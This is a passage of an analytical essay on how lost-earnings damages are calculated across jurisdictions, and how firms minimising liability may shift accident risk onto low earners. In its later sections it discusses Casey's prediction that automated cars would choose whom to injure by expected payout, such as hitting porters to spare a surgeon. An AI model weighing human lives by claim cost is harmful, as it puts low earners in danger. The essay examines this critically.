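New York's legislators have tried both kinds of wording, but their first version was much more radical. The original April 2019 text of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S5164B* (2019) would have barred courts from basing damages on income, race, ethnicity, gender, religion or sexual orientation, or even taking them into account. Read literally, the text would have stopped a court from looking at a victim's payslips. It didn't say what a court should use instead, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate lost earnings without a real or assumed income. In January 2020 the senators dropped income from the list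 and switched to a ban on reductions.

A successor bill passed the New York State Senate in May 2021 but died in the Assembly. One Assembly version would have excluded an expert's evidence if "any portion" of it rested on a listed trait. The current attempt, *Senate Bill S3888* (2025), returns to forbidding reductions and adds age and disability to the list. Taken literally, the age rule would be a problem, because a 60-year-old's claim is smaller than a 30-year-old's mainly because fewer working years remain. The bill had made no recorded progress in the Senate by June 2026.

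By late 2026, at least three states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on earnings-based damages, all of which leave an adult's earnings record in the calculation.

### An average wage for every child

Israel's rule gives courts a definite figure to use instead, which the American bans do not. Rim Abu-Hana was five months old when she was injured in a road accident. The district court considered her ethnic origin and her family's social and economic background when estimating what she would have earned. In *Migdal Insurance Company v. Abu-Hana* (2005), the Supreme Court of Israel held that courts should presume that an injured child would have earned the national average wage, regardless of sex, religion or ethnicity.

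The presumption is rebuttable. An insurer that wants a lower figure must prove why the particular case is different. A plaintiff who wants a higher one has the same burden, and could meet it by showing, for example, that he was already training as a military pilot. The Israeli news site BHOL explained these rules in a report on a religious student injured by an all-terrain vehicle at 22. The district court used the national average for him. Many men who study religion full time do little paid work, so a forecast based on his own group would probably have been much lower.

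For children, the rule removes most of the effect of family income on damages. The hypothetical ten-year-old's award was $938,000 at an average wage of $50,000. If experts could predict from the parents' circumstances that one child would earn $40,000 and another $80,000, the awards would be about $750,000 and $1.5 million. Under the presumption, both children get $938,000, so the first gains about $188,000 and the second loses about $560,000. The boy in *Kimpson*, with his graduate parents, would probably have received less under this rule than he did in Weinstein's court.

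The presumption is easier to defend when a person's future earnings are hard to forecast. For a baby, the parents' income is weak evidence of a wage 30 years away, and the presumption spares the court a long argument about it. The presumption is harder to defend for a 17-year-old with excellent grades and a university place, unless courts accept those facts as rebuttal. Once someone has a settled career, it no longer applies and the court uses the person's own earnings.

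Canadian courts have considered the narrower question of whether to use women's earnings to calculate an injured girl's damages, and their answers conflict. In *Tucker v. Asleson* (1993), British Columbia's Court of Appeal let stand an award that started from the earnings of male graduates. However, the trial judge had made a large deduction for contingencies, the risks that might have lowered the girl's earnings even without the injury, and this removed much of the benefit. Reforms that change only the wage can therefore fail, because a court can reintroduce the difference between men's and women's earnings through its estimate of the girl's chance of working.

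Alberta's Court of Appeal rejected the use of men's earnings in *MacCabe v. Westlock* (2001). The trial judge had used them to calculate damages for a teenage girl left quadriplegic by a school gymnastics accident, because the judge was unwilling to build unequal pay into the award. The appeal court held that the damages had to reflect what this particular plaintiff would probably have earned. Four years later, in *Walker v. Ritchie*, Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted figures that combined men's and women's earnings for another teenage girl. The courts disagreed about which figures were accurate. In either province, a woman with an established job would still claim based on her own pay.

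### European practice

European courts use neutral figures mostly out of habit and partly because they lack data. In *Biased Damages Awards*, Dominioni (2018) compared England, France and Italy with the United States and found that none of the three European countries uses race-based tables. France and Italy also mostly avoid splitting figures by sex. With some exceptions, Italian authorities don't collect data on wages, working years or life expectancy by race, so an expert would struggle to produce a race-based table.

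An Italian court typically multiplies the victim's yearly net earnings by the share of earning capacity lost and by a capitalisation rate, a number that turns a yearly loss into a lump sum. For someone earning €30,000 who has lost 15 per cent of their earning capacity, the yearly loss is €4,500. Until recently, judges took the capitalisation rate from a royal decree of 1922, which relied on the census of 1911 and a life expectancy of 54.9 years for men and women alike. Courts were supposed to cut the result by 20 to 30 per cent because people stop working before they die, but they often skipped the cut to make up for the rise in life expectancy since 1911.

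In 2015 Italy's highest civil court told judges to use newer figures, partly because it wanted separate estimates for men and women, and it suggested a source that splits the rates by sex. Italy was moving towards a demographic table while American reformers were trying to stop using them. The change should help women on balance, because it counts their longer lives, and the courts that Dominioni describes didn't adjust for their shorter average working lives. The wage figures that Italian courts use, such as the national or industry average, are the same for both sexes.

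England is a partial exception. Its courts rely on the Ogden Tables, a set of multipliers updated by a working party of actuaries, lawyers and accountants. The tables give women a higher starting multiplier than men because women live longer, but then usually reduce it by more for time out of work. In *Van Wees v. Karkour* (2007), the judge held that an award should reflect the pay gap between men and women, but that the gap would narrow during the claimant's career. This partly answers the objection to using past wages to estimate future losses, although someone still has to guess how fast the gap will close.

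European practice is more neutral than American practice about race and sex, but not about class. When the victim is a child, English and Italian courts don't distinguish by sex, but they do adjust the expected income to the family's social and economic status, so a child with richer parents can receive more for the same injury. Adjusting for family status was also part of the Israeli district court's approach to Abu-Hana, which the Supreme Court rejected.

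### The same formula for town and country

China went further by excluding the victim's own salary from the calculation of the main payment for a death. Ellen Bublick, reviewing American damages rules on Jotwell, summarised the Chinese formula as twenty times average earnings in the victim's locality. For years, however, under a 2003 Supreme People's Court interpretation, an urban resident's family received twenty years of the locality's average urban disposable income, while a rural resident's family received twenty years of its average rural income. The courts counted fewer years for victims over 60.

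In 2021 average disposable income was 47,412 yuan for urban residents and 18,931 yuan for rural residents. Based on these national figures, compensation would have been about 948,000 yuan for an urban death and 379,000 yuan for a rural one. Courts used local figures, so the amounts varied, but the urban payment was usually far larger.

The rule became notorious after a road accident in Chongqing killed three schoolgirls in December 2005. The families of the two girls with urban registration each received about 200,000 yuan. The family of He Yuan, who had rural registration, received less than half as much. A tort law that took effect in 2010 allowed courts to award the same sum for everyone killed in one accident, but this helped rural families only when an urban victim died in the same accident. In 2019 the Supreme People's Court told provincial courts to pilot a single standard, and in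 2022 it amended its interpretation to apply the urban figure to everyone from May 1 of that year.

Because the court chose the urban figure rather than an average of the two, payments to rural families rose without any cut to those for urban families. On the national figures for 2021, the payment for a rural death rises by about 570,000 yuan, which defendants and their insurers pay. The same change applies to compensation for permanent disability, which is also based on average income and then adjusted for the severity of the disability.

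The deaths of a banker and a cleaner in the same city now lead to the same basic payment, provided both are under 60. The payment still varies by place, since average urban income in Shanghai is more than twice that in the poor north-western province of Gansu. Individual earnings still affect a smaller part of the claim, because an injured person can recover the pay actually lost during treatment. The formula undercompensates some families for their financial loss, as a high earner's dependants receive twenty years of an average person's income regardless of what they had been living on.

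### The September 11th fund

The first September 11th Victim Compensation Fund took claims from 2001 to 2003, and its administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, used the men's working-life tables for women as well. In Boudreaux's 1983 comparison, such a rule would have added about $100,000 to the woman's award. The fund still used each victim's own wage, so a woman who had earned 80 per cent of a male colleague's pay had a correspondingly smaller economic loss.

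Feinberg also capped the earnings counted in the fund's standard calculation at the 98th percentile, which was $231,000 a year. Families of people who had earned more could ask for an individual assessment. Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to about $7.1 million. Some families of high earners sued over his methods, and the federal courts ruled for him in 2003.

Congress had instructed Feinberg to consider each victim's economic loss, so he could not pay every family the same amount. He later argued that any future fund should pay equal amounts. When he distributed the donations made after the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, he gave the same amount to the family of each person killed. A fund of donations can ignore earnings more easily than a court can, because its payments are gifts and nobody has a legal right to full compensation from it.

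The current version of the fund has replaced the men's table with one for the general population, which treats men and women alike but gives both fewer working years than the men's table would. The fund also ignores annual income above $200,000. It therefore counts the same income for a surgeon earning $400,000 as for a lawyer earning $200,000, and one-eighth of that for a porter earning $25,000. A cap like this stops damages from rising with income at the top, but most people's damages still depend on what they earn.

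### The reforms compared

Of the reforms in the table, only China's takes an adult's own salary out of the main payment.

| Reform | Baseline used | Who gains | Do an adult's own earnings still count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New Jersey and D.C. laws | Left open: men's, blended or other figures that don't lower the award | Women and members of lower-earning racial groups | Yes |
| Oregon law | Figures that ignore race but may be split by sex | Members of lower-earning racial groups | Yes |
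| Federal bill (not passed) | Figures that ignore race and sex | Women and members of lower-earning racial groups, in federal courts | Yes |
| *Abu-Hana* in Israel | National average wage | Children and young adults with below-average forecasts | Yes, once they have an established career |
| Canadian rulings | Men's or combined earnings in some cases, women's in others | Some injured girls | Yes |
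| Italian and French practice | Mostly figures not split by race or sex; in Italy, adjusted to family status for children | Women and racial minorities, compared with American practice | Yes |
| China's 2022 rule | Twenty years of local urban disposable income | Rural residents | No for death and permanent disability; yes for pay lost during treatment |
| First September 11th fund | Men's working lives and the victim's own wage | Women | Yes, up to $231,000 a year in the standard calculation |

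## What real payouts depend on

Under most of these reforms, a high earner still has a larger claim for lost earnings than a low earner. But an operator pays nothing if the victim never claims or can't establish liability, and when it does pay, lost earnings are only part of the bill. Once an injury has happened:

expected payout = chance of a claim × chance of liability × (economic damages + noneconomic damages)

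The chance of liability here includes settlements, since most defendants who pay do so without a trial. Income affects economic damages directly. It may also affect the other three factors, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Who makes a claim

Most people injured by a doctor's negligence never sue. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* matched malpractice claims to the records of more than 30,000 New York hospital patients. The researchers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, of whom eight had filed a claim.

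Poor patients are especially unlikely to sue. Helen Burstin, a doctor in Boston, led *Do the poor sue more?* (1993), which used about 31,000 records from 51 New York hospitals to test the belief that poor patients are litigious. Poor and uninsured patients were significantly less likely to sue, even after the researchers allowed for whether treatment had injured them. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that poor patients sued only 10 to 20 per cent as often as middle- and upper-middle-class patients. *Do the poor sue more?* concluded that fear of lawsuits should not put doctors off treating the poor. But the finding also means that a defendant who looks only at payouts would expect to pay less for injuring a poor patient.

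In Utah and Colorado, 97 per cent of patients injured by negligence did not sue, according to *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado*. The odds of being on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were 3.6 times as high among those who didn't sue as among those who did. The odds of being a low earner were 1.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.2, so there may have been no difference.

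Part of the explanation is probably that injury lawyers in the United States usually take a share of the award and get nothing if they lose. Suppose a case costs a lawyer $150,000 to run, has a 50 per cent chance of success and would bring a fee of one-third of the award. If the claim is worth $1.2 million, the expected fee is $200,000 and the lawyer takes the case. If it is worth $600,000, the expected fee is $100,000 and the lawyer turns it down. Halving the damages has therefore removed the chance of any payout. Schwartz and Appel write in *Perspectives on the Future of Tort Damages* that the expected total often determines whether anyone sues.

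Similarly, fewer people on lower incomes in England have brought clinical negligence claims since Parliament removed legal aid from most such claims in 2012, according to *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim*, a review of research on claims against the National Health Service. Solicitors working on a no-win, no-fee basis assess cases by their strength and value.

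All of this evidence comes from medicine, and the American data are more than 30 years old. The income gap in claiming is probably smaller for road accidents, because someone hit by a van usually knows what happened, while patients often don't know that a mistake caused their injury.

### Who wins, and in front of which jury

The best-known data on who wins compare plaintiffs by race, so they are only indirect evidence about income. *Deep Pockets, Empty Pockets* (Chin and Peterson, 1985), a study for the American research organisation RAND, analysed more than 9,000 civil jury trials held in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979. After allowing for the type of lawsuit, the plaintiff's injuries and losses, and the other parties involved, it found that Black plaintiffs lost more often than white plaintiffs and received smaller awards when they won. Avraham puts those awards at about three-quarters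 of what an equivalent white plaintiff received.

The two disadvantages multiply. For example, if white plaintiffs had won 50 per cent of their cases and Black plaintiffs 45 per cent (both invented rates), a Black plaintiff's claim would have been worth about 68 per cent of a white plaintiff's on average. Chin and Peterson warn that the patterns could reflect features of the cases that their analysis couldn't fully account for. The most recent of these trials took place 47 years ago, so the figures are not a reliable guide to juries today.

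Corporate defendants in Cook County paid a third more than individuals did. When the claimed injuries were very severe, juries were also more likely to find corporations liable. A company running automated vans would be a corporate defendant, so it would pay every victim more than an individual would, but that alone wouldn't change the ratio between the surgeon's payout and the porter's.

Some evidence suggests that accidents in poor places cost defendants more. *Race, poverty, and American tort awards*, which draws on three datasets, found that each additional percentage point of Black poverty in a county tends to raise the average injury award by 3 to 10 per cent. A five-point difference would imply an increase of roughly 16 to 61 per cent. A separate analysis of federal trials found no robust evidence of this pattern, and awards were lower where Black people made up more of the population.

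The county effect, if it is real, comes from the jury pool. A surgeon and a porter injured on the same street would face jurors from the same county, so the effect would do little to narrow the gap between their payouts. It could matter more to an operator deciding which counties to work in.

### How judges estimate earnings

Israeli courts are not allowed to use tables split by ethnicity or sex, so their decisions are useful for studying other sources of bias. Researchers there took 1,194 district court decisions in road accident cases from 1978 to 2018, sampled about 100 from each decade, and kept the 236 that contained enough information. In each case, they compared the victim's wage at the time of the accident with the wage the judge thought the victim would have gone on to earn.

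In every version of the analysis, the victim's wage at the time of the accident determined at least 88 per cent of the estimate, and judges cited other evidence about the victim's prospects in only 70 cases. This strongly supports the premise that economic damages depend on income.

The researchers found that estimates differed by ethnicity and sex even after allowing for the victim's wage, age, disability and the year of the accident. Estimates for Mizrahi Jews, whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa, were 2,556 shekels a month lower than those for Ashkenazi Jews, whose families came from Europe. Estimates for Arabs were 2,751 shekels lower than for Ashkenazi Jews, and estimates for women were 693 shekels lower than for men.

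The results were very similar when the researchers also held occupation constant. They estimated the ethnic gaps between otherwise similar victims at about two-sevenths of the median monthly wage, or roughly 2,100 shekels. For someone who can never work again, that comes to more than 750,000 shekels over 30 years, before discounting. The *Abu-Hana* presumption doesn't prevent such losses for victims with established careers.

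The sample is small, and the researchers had to infer ethnicity mainly from surnames. Judges may also have known things about a victim's prospects that they left out of their written decisions. But awards for medical costs and noneconomic harm did not differ between the groups, which suggests that the problem lies in predicting careers, where a judge can still have a group average in mind even if tables split by group are banned.

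### Pain, suffering and "thick skin"

Jurors may value a porter's pain less than a surgeon's, though in principle the two are worth the same. Sommers and Cheek (2026), in *Noneconomic Tort Damages and Biased Beliefs About Vulnerability to Harm*, discuss experiments in which people judged the same harm to be less severe when the victim had lower social and economic status. Participants thought that a paper cut hurts a rich person more than a poorer one, and that bullying does more damage to a five-year-old from a well-off family.

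Sommers and Cheek call this "thick skin bias". They add that, if anything, the reverse is true, since people on low incomes often lack the resources that help others recover. But the experiments measured beliefs about harm, and a juror who holds such a belief might still award the usual sum. Sommers and Cheek call for research into how the bias affects damages.

Gilboa (2022), in *The Color of Pain*, makes a related argument about race. Pain-and-suffering awards don't depend on earnings, so tables of wages and working lives can't explain a racial gap in them. Gilboa's explanation is that these awards depend mainly on the severity of the injury, and research shows that medical staff often judge Black patients' conditions to be less serious than they are. Jurors may share this bias, and then have it reinforced by medical evidence that sounds objective. Gilboa proposes tables showing the ratio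 between average awards to Black and white plaintiffs, which courts could use to narrow the gap.

There is not enough direct evidence on awards to support the argument. Avraham notes that data on race and jury awards are very limited and the results are mixed. In one simulated civil rape case, college students awarded more to the white plaintiff, while adults eligible for jury service awarded more to the Black plaintiff.

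There is more evidence on sex. Avraham cites data on 6,771 people who won jury awards in the 1960s. Men received 6 per cent more than the average for their type of injury, medical costs and lost wages, and women received 2 per cent less. In later experiments, mock jurors considered future pay rises and inflation when deciding what to award for a man's death, but for a woman in the same position they tended to pick a number that seemed fair. This result concerns economic damages, and it shows how hard it is to separate the two parts of an award when a jury sets both.

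### $176 million for two children

Payouts do not simply follow earnings. If they did, payouts for children's deaths would be among the smallest, but in June 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $176 million to the parents of Mark and Jacob Iskander, aged 11 and 8, whom a speeding driver had killed in a marked crosswalk in 2020. The damages were for wrongful death and emotional distress, according to ABC News' *Jury awards $176M for wrongful deaths of young brothers* (2026). The family's lawyers, Panish | Shea | Ravipudi (2026), list the entire sum as noneconomic. The jury then added $22.17 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

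The compensation averages $88 million per boy. The hypothetical ten-year-old's lost earnings came to $938,000, which would have added about 1 per cent to either brother's award. In a case like this, the job a child would have had as an adult hardly affects the total.

This case is unusual. The driver, Rebecca Grossman, was already serving 15 years to life for second-degree murder over the same crash. The family's lawyer told the jury that she drove 73 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour zone after drinking, though her lawyer denied that she was impaired. In the Daily Journal's *Nearly $200M wrongful death verdict highlights rarity of punitive damages* (2026), lawyers attributed the size of the verdict to unusually egregious facts, a rare punitive award and strategic decisions at trial.

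A plaintiff may also receive less than a jury awards, because judges can reduce the verdict, appeal courts can overturn it, and the defendant may not have the money. Most claims settle before a jury hears them, and the settlement depends partly on how much insurance is available. If a driver has $100,000 of cover and no savings, the surgeon and the porter will probably each settle for $100,000. Payouts are therefore most likely to rise with income when the defendant can pay in full, as large companies usually can.

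Large companies face punitive damages too. After a 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, a jury awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, so more than 80 per cent of the total was punishment for the company's conduct. The law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to set the verdict aside.

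Such verdicts are a poor guide to a typical settlement, but an operator has to include them when calculating an expected payout, because it is an average. If one in every 1,000 child deaths led to an $88 million payment, that alone would add $88,000 to the expected payout for each death, whatever the parents earned.

### Caps and financial-loss rules

Some legislatures cap noneconomic damages, which makes lost earnings a larger share of the total. Suppose a victim has lost $1 million in earnings and a jury values the pain and suffering at $3 million. Earnings make up a quarter of the award. If the law caps noneconomic damages at $250,000, the total falls to $1.25 million and earnings make up 80 per cent of it.

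Other schemes exclude noneconomic damages entirely. *The Racial Implications of Tort Reform* (Doroshow and Widman, 2007) mentions a compensation fund for catastrophically injured newborns that pays neither noneconomic nor punitive damages. Some wrongful death statutes compensate the family only for its financial loss. The U.S. Death on the High Seas Act generally does this, except for commercial aviation accidents.

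Under a strict financial-loss rule, the Iskanders' claim would have been worth very little. Parents usually spend far more on a young child than the child will ever give them, so a court might find that they had lost little beyond the cost of a funeral. Such a rule sets low damages for the deaths of children and unpaid carers and high damages for the deaths of high earners with families.

### How the ratio shrinks

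Suppose two people suffer the same disabling injury. One loses $2 million in earnings and the other $1 million. For simplicity, this example leaves out medical costs, which would have the same effect as an equal noneconomic award.

| Rule | Higher earner's payout | Lower earner's payout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss only | $2 million | $1 million | 2.0 |
| Plus noneconomic damages capped at $250,000 | $2.25 million | $1.25 million | 1.8 |
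| Plus $1 million each in noneconomic damages | $3 million | $2 million | 1.5 |
| Plus $3 million each in noneconomic damages | $5 million | $4 million | 1.25 |

If the lower earner's loss is E and each victim receives N in noneconomic damages, the ratio of the higher earner's damages to the lower earner's is (2E + N) ÷ (E + N). It falls towards 1 as N grows but never reaches it. The dollar gap stays at $1 million.

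The last row assumes that the jury treats the two victims' suffering equally. If thick skin bias led it to award the lower earner $2 million for pain and suffering instead of $3 million, the ratio would rise from 1.25 to 1.67. An unequal chance of claiming can have the same effect. Suppose both victims would be awarded $3 million for pain and suffering, and each would have a 70 per cent chance of establishing liability if they claimed, but the higher earner has an 80 per cent chance of claiming and the lower earner 60 per cent. The expected payouts are then $2.8 million and $1.68 million, again a ratio of 1.67.

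The first September 11th fund shows the same narrowing in real payments. Families did not have to prove that anyone was at fault, so the differences come from the damages calculation and the deductions that followed. Dividing the fund's total awards for deaths by the number of claims in each income band gives these averages:

| Victim's annual income | Death claims | Average award |
|---|---|---|
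| $1 to $24,999 | 163 | $1.10 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.52 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.30 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.39 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 89 | $4.75 million |
| $1 million to $1,999,999 | 52 | $5.67 million |
| $2 million or more | 25 | $6.29 million |

Awards rise with income in every row, but much more slowly than income. Victims who earned between $1 million and $2 million had at least 40 times the income of those in the lowest band, but their families received only about five times as much as families in that band. One reason is that the fund normally paid the same noneconomic amounts whatever the victim had earned: $250,000 for each death, plus $100,000 for a spouse and each dependant. The cap on income in the standard calculation also held down the top awards. In addition, the fund deducted life insurance and similar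 payments, which averaged about $856,000 per death and were probably larger for high earners.

Income alone was a poor predictor of a family's award. Awards for victims aged 35 or under who had earned $50,000 or less ranged from $250,000 to $3.2 million (Department of Justice, 2005).

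## Why minimising liability shifts risk to low earners

On average, injuring a high earner costs a firm more in damages than injuring a low earner. A firm can therefore cut its damages bill either by preventing injuries or by shifting the same number of injuries to people with smaller claims. The targeting incentive is the financial reason to shift them, and a firm can act on it without intending to injure anyone.

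### The school-bus manager

Avraham illustrates the incentive with a company that drives pupils to single-sex private schools in neighbourhoods that are either all white or all Black. The company has modern buses and older, less safe ones, and some of its drivers are safer than others. When the manager asks for a cheaper way to handle accidents, the staff propose sending the best drivers and buses to the white boys' schools and the worst to the Black girls' schools, because tables split by race and sex make a Black girl's claim smaller. The legal department approves the plan and warns that rejecting it might breach the manager's duty to the company.

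Invented figures can show how the plan works, since Avraham gives none for accidents. Over ten years, a modern bus will injure two pupils and an old bus four. Each claim costs $2 million at the boys' school and $1.5 million at the girls' school. If the boys get the modern bus, the company pays $4 million for the boys and $6 million for the girls, a total of $10 million. If the girls get it, the total is $11 million. Six pupils are injured under either plan, but the cheaper one gives the girls twice the boys' risk.

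When a choice is all or nothing, a small difference in payouts can produce a large difference in risk. If a boy's claim in this example cost only 1 per cent more than a girl's, the company would still save money by giving the boys the modern bus, and the girls' risk would still be double the boys'.

In Avraham's delivery-company version, the firm also chooses where to drive. Its vans slow down in white neighbourhoods, where a crash costs more. Slow driving wastes time, so the firm sends more traffic through Black neighbourhoods. Avraham also points out that the incentive can put the higher-earning group at greater risk. Women live longer, so their claims for future care and suffering can be larger. If those claims made up most of the damages, a manufacturer would have more reason to skimp on testing products for men.

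### How much care each person gets

Many precautions come in small amounts, such as a slightly lower speed or a slightly wider gap. Suppose a firm spends x dollars on protecting one person, p(x) is the remaining chance of injuring that person, and D is the payout. Suppose also that the firm is under strict liability, which means that it pays for every injury it causes, whether or not it was careless. It chooses x to minimise

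x + p(x)D

Each extra dollar usually buys less safety than the one before. A simple formula with this property is p(x) = p0·exp(−kx), where p0 is the risk with no precautions and k measures how quickly spending reduces it. One more dollar lowers the risk by about k·p(x), which lowers the expected payout by k·p(x)·D. The firm stops spending when that saving falls to one dollar, so k·p(x)·D = 1 and

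p(x) = 1/(kD)

The remaining risk is therefore inversely proportional to the payout. Someone whose injury costs the firm half as much faces twice the risk. But if the payout is so small that even the first dollar of care isn't worth spending, the firm spends nothing and the risk stays at p0.

PropertyCasualty360's *It's hard to have a discussion about this* (2022) describes two fast-food managers who had the same salary, but the estimate of lost earnings was 24 per cent higher for the white man. The table uses those estimates as an example and treats them as the whole payout. It assumes a starting risk of 1 in 1,000 and a k of 0.01, so every $69 spent on care halves the risk.

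| | White manager | Black manager |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | $2,069,865 | $1,666,297 |
| Spending on care | $303 | $281 |
| Remaining risk | 48 in a million | 60 in a million |
| Expected payout | $100 | $100 |

The firm spends $22 less on the Black manager, and his risk is 24 per cent higher. Adding $3 million of noneconomic damages to each payout would cut the difference in risk to about 9 per cent.

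The direction of this result doesn't depend on the exponential formula. Let H mark the firm's best choice when the payout is high and L its best choice when the payout is low. Neither choice can cost more than the other at its own payout, so

x_H + p_H·D_H ≤ x_L + p_L·D_H

x_L + p_L·D_L ≤ x_H + p_H·D_L

Adding the two lines and cancelling the spending gives (p_H − p_L)(D_H − D_L) ≤ 0, so the person with the higher payout never faces the higher risk, however care and risk are related. The size of the effect depends on that relationship. With p(x) = p0/(1 + cx), where c is another constant, risk is inversely proportional to the square root of the payout, and the 24 per cent gap produces only 11 per cent more risk for the person with the lower payout.

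The firm gains very little from treating the two managers differently. If it gave both the level of care that suits their average payout, its costs would rise by about 60 cents a person, on a total of $393. Few people running a safety programme would redesign it to save that much. Software that searches for the lowest total would find the saving anyway, because the search costs the firm almost nothing.

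### Machines that minimise liability

In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) predicts that profit-seeking firms will build robots that "will not maximize morality, but minimize liability". The idea comes from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described a "bad man" who cares nothing for ethics but strongly wants to avoid paying money. Casey expects a robot to rank its options by expected cost, measuring the size of each harm largely by what the law would make the firm pay.

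In Casey's example, the liability rule determines whom an automated car injures, even though the physical facts and the moral choice stay the same. Five teenagers chase a ball into the road, and the car can either hit them or swerve and overturn with its one passenger inside. Under strict liability, the firm pays for everyone the car injures, so the car swerves because one payout is cheaper than five. Under contributory negligence, which bars claims from victims whose own carelessness helped cause the accident, the firm owes the teenagers nothing. It would pay only for the passenger's injury, so the car hits the teenagers.

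Casey assumes the victims' payouts are about equal. If each teenager's claim instead costs $1 million, the car still swerves under strict liability unless the passenger's claim exceeds $5 million, and few victims' claims differ fivefold. With only two people in the road, the threshold drops to $2 million. In the earlier van example, the surgeon's claim was $3 million and the porter's was $1 million, so the car would hit two porters to spare one surgeon.

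Most American states no longer bar every claim by a careless victim. They reduce the damages in proportion to the victim's share of the fault (Porat, 2011, *Misalignments in Tort Law*). Most still bar claims by victims who were mainly to blame, so suppose the five teenagers were 45 per cent at fault. Their claims would cost the firm $2.75 million in total. The car would therefore swerve if its passenger were the porter, but not if the passenger were the surgeon.

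Casey's evidence for the prediction is thin. The main example is Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps close to the legal speed limit. This suggests engineers design around legal rules, but a speed limit protects everyone on the road equally, whatever their claims would cost. In a footnote, Casey lists complications such as insurance, media backlash and uncertainty about what courts will do, and replies that they would make the robots' behaviour more nuanced but no more ethical. That reply seems hasty, because some of these complications could remove the reason to treat victims differently.

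### What a common standard of care changes

The derivation assumed strict liability, but most injury claims against drivers depend on negligence. Under this rule, an injurer pays only if they took too little care. In the version that economists favour, named after the judge Learned Hand, an injurer is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Courts apply the same standard whoever the victim is. Porat found no decision that set different standards for driving in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

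The targeting argument faces a serious objection. A firm that meets the common standard owes no damages to either the surgeon or the porter, so it has no reason to treat them differently based on the size of their claims.

Porat replies that the firm may choose not to meet the standard around low earners. In his example, a risk carries an expected loss of 15 for a high earner, 5 for a low earner and 10 on average. Courts demand any precaution that costs less than 10, so they would require one that costs 7 and removes the risk. The firm pays 7 to avoid a liability of 15 around high earners, but around low earners it can skip the precaution, admit negligence and expect to pay only 5.

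With gradual precautions, whether this happens depends on which injuries a negligent firm must pay for. If it must pay for every injury once it falls below the standard, a small shortfall is expensive. With the exponential formula, ignoring the standard then saves money only if the victim's payout is below about 37 per cent (1/e) of the payout the standard assumes. Porat instead assumes that the firm pays only for injuries that proper care would have prevented. A small shortfall then costs little, so the firm gives low earners only as much care as their payouts justify.

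The table uses the surgeon's $3 million claim and the porter's $1 million claim, with the same p0 and k as before. The standard of care suits the average claim of $2 million.

| Rule | Surgeon's risk, per million | Porter's risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 33 | 100 |
| Negligence, paying for every injury | 50 | 50 |
| Negligence, paying only for injuries that proper care would have prevented | 50 | 100 |

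In principle, American law is closer to the last row, because plaintiffs must prove that the negligence caused their injury, but it is often hard to tell which injuries proper care would have prevented. According to Porat, firms that fear being wrongly found negligent will also take more care than the law requires around high earners, where a court's mistake is expensive, but typically not around low earners.

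The school-bus plan survives the objection because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence on the job, and every large fleet has drivers who make mistakes. Avraham reports that FedEx had more than 30,000 vehicles on the road and averaged about three accidents a day, with a death or injury every two and a half days. After a crash, the court asks how the driver behaved, but rarely why the company gave the route to a weaker driver or built a depot in one district and not another. Payouts affect such choices only if the firm expects to be at fault some of the time, as any firm with a large fleet should.

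Automated vehicles could change which liability rule applies. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, models a fault rule under which manufacturers meet the required safety standard and pay no damages. People still travel too much, because liability depends on the vehicle's safety and not on its mileage. Shavell reports that many commentators want manufacturers to be strictly liable instead, whereas American law now generally requires a defect in the product. Strict liability would strengthen the targeting incentive by making every payout part of the manufacturer's costs. Shavell prefers to make injurers pay damages to the state, which would leave the incentive in place if the state measured harm by lost earnings.

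### Unknown victims, insurance and bad publicity

A firm can shift risk towards people whose injuries will cost it less only if it can identify them in advance. Porat thinks doctors, employers, landowners and polluters often can, but most injurers can't. A driver knows which street he is on but not who the pedestrians are, and high and low earners use the same streets. If 60 per cent of the people on one street have the surgeon's claim and 40 per cent the porter's, and the proportions are reversed on the next street, the average claims are $2.2 million and $1.8 million. The surgeon's claim is three times the porter's, but the average claim on the first street is only 22 per cent higher than on the second. Porat adds that precautions are sometimes "sticky", since nobody can expect drivers to change their habits from one street to the next. Stickiness protects low earners less when software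 is driving, because software can adjust its speed at every junction.

Insurance weakens the incentive too. Avraham points out that car insurers raise premiums after an accident without regard to the victim's race or sex. If a driver's premium rises by the same amount whoever is hurt, the driver saves nothing when the victim has a smaller claim. But operators of large fleets often insure themselves or pay the first part of each claim, so they bear more of the difference between a large claim and a small one. Insurers also have their own reason to prefer smaller claims.

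Publicity can make an openly discriminatory policy too costly. Casey recounts that in 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive, Christoph von Hugo, implied that the company's future automated cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died. Within days, after widespread criticism, the company said he had been misquoted and that it sought the highest possible safety for all road users. A pattern hidden in millions of small driving decisions would attract less attention than an executive's remark, so a company would face less pressure to change it.

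Juries can also punish a firm for targeting by awarding punitive damages, which depend on how reprehensible the conduct was. A memo assigning the worst buses to Black girls would be damning evidence, so this deterrent works best against plans that somebody wrote down. The plan saves the bus company $1 million over ten years, but a 1 per cent chance of a punitive award like the $200 million in the Tesla Autopilot case would add $2 million to its expected costs.

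### Whether the shift saves society money

The conventional view in law and economics is that plans like the bus plan can make society better off, though many readers will find this one appalling. Avraham explains the reasoning with the example of a white boy and a Black girl whose parents have the same jobs and pay and live in the same neighbourhood. Losing a leg would cost either child $1 million in medical care, suffering and similar losses. It would also cost the boy $1 million in predicted earnings and the girl $500,000. A better driver would cut the risk of this injury from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, which is worth $2,000 to the boy and $1,500 to the girl.

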